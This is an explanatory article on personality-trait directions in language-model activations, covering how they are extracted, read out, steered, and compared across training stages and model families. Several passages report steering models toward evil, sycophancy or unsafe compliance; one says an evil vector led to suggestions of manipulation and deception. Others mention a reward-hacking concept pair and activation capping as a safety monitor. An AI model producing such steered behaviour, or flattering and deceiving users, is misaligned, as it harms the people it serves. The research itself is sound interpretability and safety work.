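# Personality traits as directions in language-model activations, and how stable they are across model families and training

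## What does it mean for a trait to be a direction in a model's activations?

A trait direction is a vector (a list of numbers) that researchers associate with a personality trait in a language model. To find one for warmth, they run the model on warm text and on cold text, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and subtract the cold average from the warm average. They can then measure how far the model's activations lie along this direction to estimate how warm the current text is. They can also add the vector to the activations while the model writes, which tends to make the output warmer. *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary for general readers from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes both uses for three traits, namely evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a propensity to invent facts.

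A measurement of this kind would be more useful if the direction for sycophancy stayed the same when someone repeated the extraction, trained the model further, or moved to another developer's model. Almost all the public evidence on this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, because the technique needs access to a model's internals. Most of these models have roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, and results from them may not hold for larger systems.

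### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the numbers into a score for every possible next token.

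For each token, a layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so a single running vector collects contributions from every layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and an "activation" here means its value at one token and one layer. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, where each activation has 3,584 entries and is therefore a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Lengths and angles in this space follow the same rules as in two dimensions.

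### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a concept could correspond to a direction is older than chatbots. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the vectors a neural network assigned to words, the step from "queen" to "king" was about the same as the step from "woman" to "man". The modern version, the linear representation hypothesis, goes back to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022, and 447 new ones in 2025.

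If the hypothesis holds for warmth, a step along one fixed direction corresponds to more warmth whether the text is about tax returns or a funeral. An activation can represent many concepts at once, because one point can lie far along many directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a vector with large components for "tallness", "symmetry", "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn".

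The strong form of this claim, that networks represent *all* their features as straight directions, is almost certainly false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples. Some models place the days of the week on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, which no single direction can capture. Others place the numbers used in addition on a spiral. The weak form, that *some* features are directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

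The survey recommends that every claim name the model, layer, feature and data on which it was tested. Its best example is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activation's entries, to predict what stood on each square. They first tried probes for black against white, which were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%, so the activations did encode the board linearly, but by whose piece was on a square rather than by its colour. Results also depend on the test data. One set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of analogies and below 30% on a larger one. A trait word such as "warmth" is at least as open to interpretation as a piece on a board, so a failed search for a warmth direction may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong contrast.

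Lee and colleagues also separate the claim that an observer can recover a feature from the activations from the claim that the model's later computation uses it. The literature often conflates the two. A probe can support only the first claim, so evidence for the second has to come from an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the activation and observes the output.

### Traits and personas

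Geng and colleagues follow personality psychology in treating a trait as a stable characteristic that people infer from how someone speaks and acts. They place each trait on a scale between two poles, such as cowardly and brave. A scale like this can be pictured as a straight line, which may be partly why traits have been popular subjects for this method.

A persona is a whole character that a model enacts, such as a trickster, a teacher or the default helpful assistant, and it combines many traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, note that nobody has defined "persona" precisely for language models and that recent papers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". So the "persona vectors" for evil or sycophancy are trait directions in the sense used here. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) distinguishes roles from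 traits, mapping one space from roles that a model can play and another from 240 traits such as *speculative*, *dramatic* and *acerbic*.

### Extracting, reading and steering

The usual way to get a trait direction is the difference in means. For each text, the researcher averages the activations at one layer over the text's tokens, then averages over all the texts of each kind:

v = (mean activation on text that shows the trait) − (mean activation on text that shows its absence or opposite)

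Suppose a model's activations had only two entries. The mean activation is (3, 1) over many warm replies and (1, 1) over many cold ones. The difference is (2, 0), so warmth in this model runs along the axis of the first entry. The second entry has the same mean in both groups, so it doesn't contribute to the warmth direction. It may track something else, such as the length of the reply.

A trait's direction depends on the opposite chosen for the contrast. Had the researcher contrasted warm replies with neutral, businesslike ones whose mean was (2, 0), the result would have been (1, 1), which points 45 degrees away from the original direction, (2, 0). Either direction could reasonably be called "warmth". Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 1,036 concepts in *From Stories to Features*. They treat each concept and its antagonist as a unit because, they argue,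 a single label does not fix a direction. One of their pairs contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, where an agent exploits its scoring system without solving the task, and a different antagonist would have given a different vector for goal pursuit.

To read out a trait from a new activation h, one projects h onto the direction, where h · v multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖v‖ is the length of v:

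projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

A new reply with the activation (2.5, 4) has a projection of (2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 2 = 2.5. The warm mean projects to 3 and the cold mean to 1, so the new reply is above the midpoint of 2, on the warm side.

Steering runs the other way. One adds a multiple s of the direction, rescaled to length 1, while the model generates text:

h′ = h + s · v / ‖v‖

With s = 1.5, the activation moves from (2.5, 4) to (4, 4), so only the warmth projection changes. It is now well past the mean of the warm replies, and a real model may produce poor text when its activations are so far from their usual values. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore score steered answers for fluency and relevance as well as for the concept.

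Activations are longer in some layers and models than in others, so a given s is not always the same size relative to the activation it changes. Scherbakov and colleagues and Moskvoretskii and colleagues both express the push as a fraction of the typical activation length at the layer in question. In the toy model, (2.5, 4) has a length of about 4.7, so a push of 1.5 is roughly a third of it. Other researchers add a multiple of the raw difference instead, so their coefficients are not comparable with these fractions.

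### Cosine similarity and the level of chance

To ask whether two vectors point the same way, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it, so (2, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 1. The two candidate warmth directions above, (2, 0) and (1, 1), have a cosine of 0.71.

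Some papers use the cosine between an activation and a trait direction as the readout instead of the projection. The two measures can rank activations differently. In the toy model, the new reply is warmer than the *cold* mean, (1, 1), by projection but colder by cosine (0.53 versus 0.71), because its large vertical entry tilts it away from the warmth axis. Typical raw cosines also differ between traits, so Scherbakov and colleagues express each score relative to its mean and spread over a reference set before comparing several concepts at once in long reasoning or coding sessions.

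How large a cosine can be expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions, d. Suppose one vector is fixed and the other is drawn at random, with every direction equally likely. Their cosine is then a single coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Since positive and negative values are equally likely, the cosine averages 0, and its standard deviation is 1/√d. In two dimensions the standard deviation is 0.71, so a cosine of 0.71 is no evidence that two vectors are related. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct it is 0.017, so a cosine of 0.05 is about three standard deviations from 0, even though the vectors are 87 degrees apart.

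Vectors in such spaces are therefore usually close to perpendicular, so finding two traits at right angles is weak evidence that the model has learned to keep them separate. Lee and colleagues report that this objection weakened earlier claims that right angles between unrelated concepts were a sign of meaningful structure.

A baseline of 0.017 is also too low for real trait vectors, because they come from the same model, often from answers to the same questions, and activations do not spread evenly over all the available dimensions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that, on tightly constrained prompts, the part of the residual stream that the model uses to predict the next token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions. Cosines between random vectors in 20 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 0.22. Running the same extraction with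 shuffled labels gives a safer baseline.

### Why two models' coordinates do not match

A warmth vector from a Llama model can't be usefully compared with one from a Qwen model by taking their cosine. The vectors often have different numbers of entries, so the cosine can't be computed. Even when the numbers match and it can be computed, the result is meaningless.

The reason is that one can rotate a transformer's entire residual stream without changing the model's output, as Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT*, a paper on compressing models. One multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation and every matrix that reads from it by the reverse rotation, so the two cancel. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation. The proof covers networks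 that rescale activations with RMSNorm. An older operation, LayerNorm, singles out one direction by subtracting the mean. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one must first convert a LayerNorm network to the RMSNorm form, which can be done without changing what it computes.

In the toy model, for example, rotating the plane by 90 degrees moves every point (x, y) to (−y, x). The warm mean moves to (−1, 3) and the cold mean to (−1, 1), so the warmth direction becomes (0, 2). The new reply moves to (−4, 2.5) and still projects to 2.5. The model is the same and so is every output, yet the cosine between the old warmth direction, (2, 0), and the new one is zero. Nothing makes two models trained separately from random starting weights use the same axes, so a cosine between their directions depends on their arbitrary coordinates.

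The rotation doesn't change cosines *within* one model. The other candidate for warmth, (1, 1), becomes (−1, 1), and its cosine with the main warmth direction is still 0.71. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes in general which quantities stay the same under which changes of coordinates. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosines, but uneven stretching does not. Tripling the vertical axis of the toy model turns (1, 1) into (1, 3) and lowers its cosine with (2, 0) from 0.71 to 0.32. This is mostly good news for trait research, because the symmetries the paper examines preserve angles in the residual stream. Inside the attention blocks, however, many uneven stretches leave the output unchanged, so angles between the vectors there can vary without any change in what the model computes.

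Yao and colleagues also warn about mixing methods. Papers routinely compare a probe's weights with a difference in means by cosine, since both are lists of d numbers, but the two respond differently to a change of coordinates. Under the same tripling, a difference in means of (1, 1) becomes (1, 3), while probe weights of (1, 1) must become (1, 1/3) to give the same readings. The cosine between them therefore depends on the assumed geometry.

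Differences in depth cause a smaller problem of the same sort. A trait has a separate direction at every layer, but Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, Qwen3-8B has 36 and gemma-2-9b has 42. There is no rule for deciding which layer of one model corresponds to layer 20 of another.

### The stages of training

Models that descend from one another are in a different position, and which models those are depends on how developers train them.

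In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar.

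Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model to predict the next token, now on examples of instructions and good answers. This teaches the model to use the format of a conversation and to follow requests.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without the separate reward model that earlier preference methods needed. According to Lambert, preference training mostly affects style, which makes it a likely stage for personality to shift.

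In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The score may come from a reward model trained on human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

All training after pretraining is called post-training. Developers also use post-training methods for what Lambert calls character training, the deliberate shaping of a model's personality, but they have published little about it. Outside researchers therefore depend on the few projects that release intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. OLMo-3-7B, the main model Moskvoretskii and colleagues study, has public pretraining checkpoints and public SFT, DPO and RLVR versions, each trained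 from the one before.

### Three senses of stability

**Same direction** means that a trait keeps nearly the same vector, with a cosine close to 1. This comparison makes sense only if the two vectors share a coordinate system, so they must come from the same model or from a model and its descendants. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights and therefore its parent's axes. Two sizes of Qwen, each trained from its own random start, do not share axes even though they belong to one family. Even within one lineage, a high cosine is easier to interpret than a low one. A cosine of 0.95 between two checkpoints is hard to explain unless both the axes and the trait's direction have stayed nearly the same. A cosine of 0.3 between checkpoints trillions of training tokens apart could mean that the model now represents the trait differently, or that the whole coordinate system has drifted,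 since the training objective does not keep it fixed.

Researchers can test whether models from different families have the **same arrangement** of traits. They compute the cosine between every pair of traits inside each model, then compare the two tables of cosines. If warmth lies close to kindness and opposite to cruelty in both models, the tables agree on those traits, even if the models have different coordinates and numbers of dimensions. The same method can compare a model with people. Psychologists have long found that the words people use for one another's traits vary, while the relations among those traits are remarkably consistent. Geng and colleagues compared a model's table of 385 trait scales with one built from human ratings of fictional characters. The method needs many traits to be informative, and its results hold only for the traits and prompts tested. Yao and colleagues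 point out that two models can show the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on another.

**Same effect** concerns whether a trait direction predicts or changes a model's behaviour to the same degree in two settings. One can compare any two models by steering each with its own vector and having a judge model, a language model used as a grader, score how strongly the trait shows in the answers. With a parent and its descendant, one can also steer one model with the other's vector. A fair comparison requires the same prompts, the same judge and pushes of comparable size, which is the practical reason for scaling the pushes to the length of the activations.

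None of the three guarantees the others. The toy model and its rotated twin match perfectly in arrangement and effect, but their warmth directions have a cosine of zero. Conversely, fine-tuning could leave the warmth vector at layer 20 unchanged but alter the later layers, so that adding the same amount of the vector no longer makes the answers warmer.

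## Can traits be read out and steered along single directions?

Saying that a direction represents a trait can mean three different things: an activation's position along the direction correlates with the trait, adding the direction to the activations changes the trait, or the model produces the trait through that direction when nobody intervenes. Experiments on open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, support the first two claims for many traits, but not all. Researchers know much less about the third.

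The usual method grew out of earlier work on steering. In 2023, Turner and colleagues changed a model's output by adding vectors to its activations (activation addition), and Zou and colleagues used contrasting prompts to find directions for concepts such as honesty (representation engineering). In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues formalised a version that averages over contrasting examples (contrastive activation addition). In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) call this method the direct forerunner of persona vectors. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the procedure in 2025 so that it needs only a trait's name and description.

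### From a written description to a vector

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied this pipeline to the Big Five, the dimensions personality psychologists use most often: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They extracted one vector for each of the two opposing poles of every dimension, ten in total. The low pole of openness, which they call *consistent*, is a convenient example because they published some of its prompts.

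The trait *consistent* is described as a preference for routine, tradition and proven methods. From this description, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large commercial model, writes five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions a model receives before a conversation. In each pair, one prompt tells the model to favour established methods and avoid experimental ideas, and the other tells it to do the opposite. Claude also writes forty questions that could be answered with either attitude, such as how a company should update its strategy or how a teacher should plan a curriculum, and a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100.

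The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. Twenty of the forty questions are for extraction and the other twenty for testing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used five prompts of each kind and generated one answer for each pairing of prompt and question, which gave 100 answers for each kind of prompt. *The Assistant Axis* used 2,400 answers for each kind of prompt per trait.

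Models don't always follow the system prompt, so a judge model scores the answers before they are averaged. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which built vectors for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, kept answers to the positive prompts only if GPT-4.1-mini scored them above 50, and answers to the negative prompts only if they scored below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also discarded incoherent text. Sometimes no answers are left to average. Zeng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil answers.

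The difference in means over the remaining answers gives one vector per layer, and the researcher keeps the layer where steering works best. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. Feng and colleagues tried their ten vectors at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each time adding the raw vector once. The average trait score was 71.4 at layer 20, compared with 56.9 at layer 15 and 56.7 at layer 25. For *careless*, the low pole of conscientiousness, the score was 84.4 at layer 20 and below 18 at layers 15 and 25. A raw vector's length differs between layers, so the steering strength may have differed too, but someone who tried only layer 15 would have concluded that carelessness hardly responds to steering.

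### Reading a trait before and after the answer

Chen and colleagues tested whether a projection could predict a trait before the model had written anything. They combined various questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, then projected the activation at the last prompt token onto the trait's vector. For evil, sycophancy and hallucination, Anthropic reports that the projection was higher on prompts where the model went on to show the trait. The vectors came from the tokens of finished answers, so this result suggests that they also work at a position not used to extract them.

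However, this design makes a correlation fairly easy to obtain. A system prompt that tells the model to flatter will raise both the projection and the flattery in the answer, so the projection may only reflect the instruction. A harder test would keep the system prompt fixed and check whether the projection still predicts which questions draw more sycophantic answers. Developers who monitor ordinary conversations need the projection to pass this test, because few users begin by asking for flattery.

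Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turned the readout into a personality test. They were dissatisfied with questionnaires, where a small change in wording can shift a model's score. Their method collects answers under positive, negative and neutral prompts, but a judge scores only the positive and negative ones. The score for the neutral condition comes from the activations. If v is the positive mean minus the negative mean, and n is the neutral mean minus the negative mean, then

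c = (n · v) / (v · v)

neutral score = negative score + c × (positive score − negative score)

In the toy model of two entries, the warm mean is (3, 1), the cold mean is (1, 1) and the businesslike mean is (2, 0). This gives v = (2, 0), n = (1, −1) and c = 0.5. If the judge scores the warm answers at 90 and the cold ones at 10, the model's neutral warmth is 50. This calculation assumes that halfway along the direction is halfway up the judge's scale. Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical theory of trait vectors, but it can't support this assumption because it already assumes that scores change almost linearly under small pushes. They also found that activations averaged over the answer gave a stronger signal than activations at prompt tokens, so a warning given before the model answers is probably less accurate.

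Most of this work uses a judge's impression of the text to assess the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) recorded the model's decisions as well as the projection and the judge's score. For example, it recorded how many dollars the model shared in the Dictator Game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. If the projection predicted the amount shared, that would be strong evidence that it measures more than tone.

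Any correlation should be measured on prompts that were not used to extract the direction. With 200 answers and 3,584 dimensions, a difference in means can separate the two groups used to compute it even if the labels are random. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows how much apparent separation comes from this effect alone.

### Steering with a single trait

According to Anthropic, Chen and colleagues experimented with seven traits. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The models were Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the vector for any of the three main traits made the model's answers show that trait.

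The effect grows with the steering coefficient. In Lambert's account of the evil vector, a coefficient of 0.5 gives slightly less ethical but still mostly helpful advice. At 1.5 the model suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it writes extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Nobody has established how far this trend continues, and Lambert cites work in which larger coefficients eventually weaken the effect. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test on the same Qwen model with the three main traits. Two judges scored the same answers, and the resulting curves had similar shapes.

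Trait scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much the text has deteriorated, so *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering methods on Chen and colleagues' traits at a fixed coherence score of 80. One method, which appears to be the ordinary constant push along the difference in means, reached an average trait score of 74.8 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only 49.8 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best method reached 87.2 on Qwen and 99.1 on Llama, so the Llama model could show the traits in coherent text, and the weak result came from the steering method. Some of the other methods also seem to use a constant push, and the best of these scored 89.0 on Llama. If they do, the difference in means isn't always the best single direction for a trait, even when a good one exists.

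Some traits hardly respond to steering. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested stylistic traits on two models, using the best layer and coefficient for each trait. Bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest to produce in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the hardest, and some vectors had little effect or made the text incoherent. This may be because rhyme and screenplay format depend on where particular words and lines fall, while steering adds the same vector at every token.

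### Scaling, adding and subtracting Big Five vectors

Feng and colleagues have published the most detailed numbers on steering personality traits. The table gives their scores for seven of the ten poles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on questions they had not used to extract the vectors. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the column headings are multiples of the raw vector.

| Pole | −1 | 0 (no steering) | +1 | +2 |
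|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Dependability and calmness have almost no room to rise, because the model already shows both traits strongly. Self-interest starts near the bottom and stays there, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. The other traits in the table respond strongly, but at different rates. Carelessness rises mostly at the first step and nervousness mostly at the second.

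Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe the relation between coefficient and trait as close to linear, based on a separate test using the BFI-44, a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. Because a model's description of itself often differs from how it behaves, they had GPT-4o rewrite the items as situations. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the steered model's responses from 1 to 5. For most vectors, the ratings had a correlation above 0.9 with the coefficient. This is weak evidence that the relation is linear, because the nervous scores in the table bend sharply and still have a correlation of 0.95 with the coefficient.

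The same questionnaire was used to test whether vectors combine. Lambert reports that adding *inventive* and *outgoing* raised extraversion by 1.13 points but openness by only 0.20. Subtracting *solitary* from *outgoing* also raised extraversion by 1.13. Subtracting *compassionate* from *outgoing* kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

Results on the 0 to 100 scale are more convincing evidence that the vectors add. The *inventive* vector alone gave an inventiveness score of 88.4, and the *nervous* vector alone gave a nervousness score of 45.6. When Feng and colleagues added both at once, the scores were 87.9 and 44.8, so neither vector interfered much with the other. Carelessness, which neither vector targets, rose from 2.8 to 11.2, and this increase was exactly the sum of the small increases each vector caused alone. However, this is only one pair at one strength, and the paper's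 description of the ten vectors as approximately orthogonal is generous, since *calm* and *dependable* have a cosine of 0.75.

Feng and colleagues also built a system that chooses new coefficients for each reply. The model first predicts from the situation how far each trait should shift, then answers with the combined vector added. On 800 situations in which a character's mood changes over a conversation, a judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one in 73 to 91% of cases, depending on the model. When the judge compared the depth and relevance of the information, the rate was only 48 to 61%, so steering mostly improved the manner of the replies.

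### What the PersonalityBench score measures

*PERSONA*'s most quoted result is a score of 9.60 on PersonalityBench, compared with 9.61 for supervised fine-tuning. The benchmark comes from *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024) and has about 90 questions for each Big Five trait. Each question describes a dilemma in at least 100 words and asks what the respondent would feel or do. GPT-4o rates from 1 to 5 how strongly an answer shows the intended pole. The score is the sum of the average ratings for the high and low poles, so it can range from 2 to 10. On openness, for example, steering towards *inventive* scored 4.91 and towards *consistent* 4.90, for a total of 9.81.

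The score measures how well a method can push a model to both extremes of a trait. It doesn't measure whether the answers are correct or useful, or whether a moderate setting gives a moderate personality. Several methods came close to the maximum on the test model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Prompting with a written description of the trait scored 9.43, prompting with a single adjective scored 8.39, and activation addition scored 8.20.

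Steering and fine-tuning tie partly because their differences on individual traits cancel out in the average. Steering scored higher on neuroticism (9.79 against 9.42) and lower on extraversion (9.45 against 9.86). Its scores also varied more from answer to answer, with a variance of 0.74 against 0.49. Feng and colleagues call the fine-tuned model an upper bound, but this is a convention, since the model came from one set of training choices.

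The low pole of agreeableness scored 4.75 out of 5 on PersonalityBench, yet the *self-interested* vector had hardly any effect in the table above. The two tests used different models, questions, judges and names for the pole (PersonalityBench calls it *antagonistic*), so either result alone would have given a misleading idea of how steerable disagreeableness is. The paper also names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model for extracting vectors. Its activations have fewer entries than those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a vector from one model can't be added directly to the other. Presumably the Llama scores come from vectors extracted in the Llama model.

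### The cost to general ability

Steering can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Chen and colleagues tested this by subtracting trait vectors from models that had picked up bad traits in fine-tuning. The traits became weaker, but Anthropic reports that the models could also lose accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and that its earlier work on steering had found similar side effects.

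Feng and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU stayed within one percentage point of its original value in all three models they tested. This only appears to contradict the previous point, because they tested the system that picks its own coefficients, and it picked values near zero for MMLU questions. The result shows that the system can avoid steering the model when steering isn't needed, but it is almost no evidence of how much strong steering would reduce accuracy.

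Their safety test did use a fixed push. Unsteered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 25.3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Adding one multiple of the *inventive* vector raised the rate to 29.8%, and *careless* raised it to 29.1%. *Nervous* and *consistent* lowered it to 21.1% and 20.5%. A personality setting that looks harmless can therefore change how often a model refuses, although it would help to know how much a random push of the same size changes the rate.

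Combining several vectors adds to the damage. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that simply stacking vectors ruined the text before the model reached the intended personality. It instead extracts the vectors in sequence, each from activations already shifted by the earlier ones. For any given personality score, this gave lower perplexity than simple stacking, meaning that a language model could predict the text more accurately.

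### Ruling out other explanations for a steering effect

A higher trait score after steering doesn't prove that the direction is specific to the trait. Any large disturbance could make a model's text stranger or sloppier, and a judge might well rate sloppy text as careless. The simplest control is to add a random vector of the same length. If that raises the carelessness score about as much, the increase isn't evidence that the trait vector is specific to carelessness.

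A random vector is a fairly weak control because it mostly falls outside the small part of the space in which real activations vary. Shuffled labels give a more demanding comparison, as they do for cosines. The researcher mixes the positive and negative answers, splits them at random and takes the difference in means as before. The two random halves have nearly the same mean, so the resulting vector is short and must be scaled up to the length of the real one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran both controls on OLMo-3-7B to validate their steering results, and they made the comparison fair by scaling every steering vector to the typical activation length.

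Feng and colleagues list many checks but don't include a random vector. Their *inventive* vector is a good substitute because it comes from the same pipeline as the *nervous* one. Adding it changed nervousness from 13.0 to 12.8 and carelessness from 2.8 to 3.5, while the *careless* vector raised carelessness to 83.8. General damage to the model can't explain a gap of that size. In another test, they held the strength of the *outgoing* vector constant and varied that of the *compassionate* vector from −1 to +2. Extraversion moved by at most 1.2 points at each of five neighbouring layers.

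Steering also needs to be tested on fresh questions, and all of these studies kept some aside. However, Feng and colleagues seem to have used the same questions to choose a layer and to report the result, which makes the separation less strict. This probably had little effect, because they had only five layers to choose from and the differences between them were large. Their PersonalityBench scores are less open to this problem because other people wrote the questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 separate neutral prompts with ten continuations each, and tested the differences for statistical significance.

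The judge model is a common weak point because it often selects the answers for extraction as well as scoring the results. Zeng and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues validated GPT-4.1-mini against human ratings, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found high agreement between the same judge and people. In a study by Feng and colleagues, three experts rated 200 answers without knowing how the model had been steered, and the average correlation between their ratings and those of GPT-4.1-mini was 0.91. This figure somewhat overstates the judge's reliability. The 20 answers for each trait came from steering strengths between −1 and +2, so many were extreme cases on which almost anyone would agree. The result is weaker evidence that the judge can tell a slightly warm answer from a neutral one, which matters more for monitoring.

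### Does the model itself use the direction?

Adding a vector can make a model sycophantic even if the model's ordinary sycophancy arises by another route. Chen and colleagues left open whether their vectors also cause traits in the model's ordinary behavior. They extracted the vectors from text that already showed the trait, so the vectors might only have recorded what the model had written, yet adding them changed what it wrote next. Anthropic calls the mechanism unclear but suspects that a persona persists in the activations over many tokens, so that signs of it in recent text also predict the text to come.

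Testing whether a model relies on a trait direction requires removing the direction when the model shows the trait by default. Feng and colleagues came close to this test when they subtracted vectors for traits that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already has. The calm score fell from 96.1 to 54.8 and the compassion score from 90.8 to 71.8. These results are consistent with the model relying on the directions, but they don't establish it, because subtracting a fixed amount may push the model towards the opposite trait instead of removing the one it had.

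A cleaner method is ablation, which deletes only the component of each activation that lies along the direction. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal, and the same approach could apply to personality, but zero is not a neutral value for traits. In the toy model, warm replies project to 3 and cold ones to 1. Deleting the component would set every reply to 0, which is colder than the average cold reply. It would make more sense to set every projection to the neutral value of 2 and see whether differences in warmth disappear.

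Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis*, follows this logic for a whole persona. It uses the direction that separates a model's default assistant from the other roles it can play. In long, emotional conversations the projection onto this direction can drift, and harmful replies can follow. Capping does nothing while the projection h · v stays above a threshold τ, and otherwise restores it to exactly τ:

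h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, and τ is the 25th percentile of the projections in a reference set of responses. Lambert reports that capping substantially reduced harmful replies with little loss of ability. Capping only returns the activation to a value the model often reaches by itself, so this is better evidence that the model uses the direction than a push beyond the normal range would be. However, it is evidence about one broad persona, not about warmth or humour.

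A different approach looks for the components that write the trait into the residual stream. *Steering at the Source* (2026) identified a set of attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, whose output is associated with a persona, and compared steering at these heads with steering at four other places in the network. For humour, steering at the selected heads gave the best control with the least damage to the text, both when adding the trait to a neutral model and when removing it from a model with a system prompt to be humorous. Steering the residual stream after the feed-forward block did more damage, especially when removing the trait. If a few heads produce most of the trait, the usual method of steering the full residual stream may work by imitating their output, while also disturbing much else in the stream.

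It may never be possible to tell from behaviour alone which direction the model uses. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that different vectors can produce the same observed effects. Two research groups could therefore extract different warmth vectors from the same model, steer it equally well with both, and be unable to tell from its answers which vector is closer to the model's own mechanism.

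## How repeatable is a trait direction within one model?

Repeatability within one model limits how much agreement a comparison between models can show. If two extractions of the sycophancy direction from the same model had a cosine similarity of 0.5, then a similarity of 0.5 between that model's direction and a fine-tuned copy's would be no evidence that fine-tuning had changed the direction.

With enough text, repeating the same procedure can give almost the same trait vector. Changing the procedure, for example by using text from a different author, moves the vector much more. Even a highly repeatable vector may push the model the wrong way on many prompts.

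### Repeating the extraction with new stories

The most thorough test comes from Scherbakov and colleagues. Their dataset, Feature Stories, contains about 2 million short stories on 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, from the poles of the Big Five to errors in computer code. The only human input for each pair is a sentence or two describing the contrast. A language model then invents a situation and writes two stories about it, one for each side, with the same characters and setting. Two models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each covered ten situations in every combination of five languages and ten genres. This produced 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, and the dataset cost about $500 to generate.

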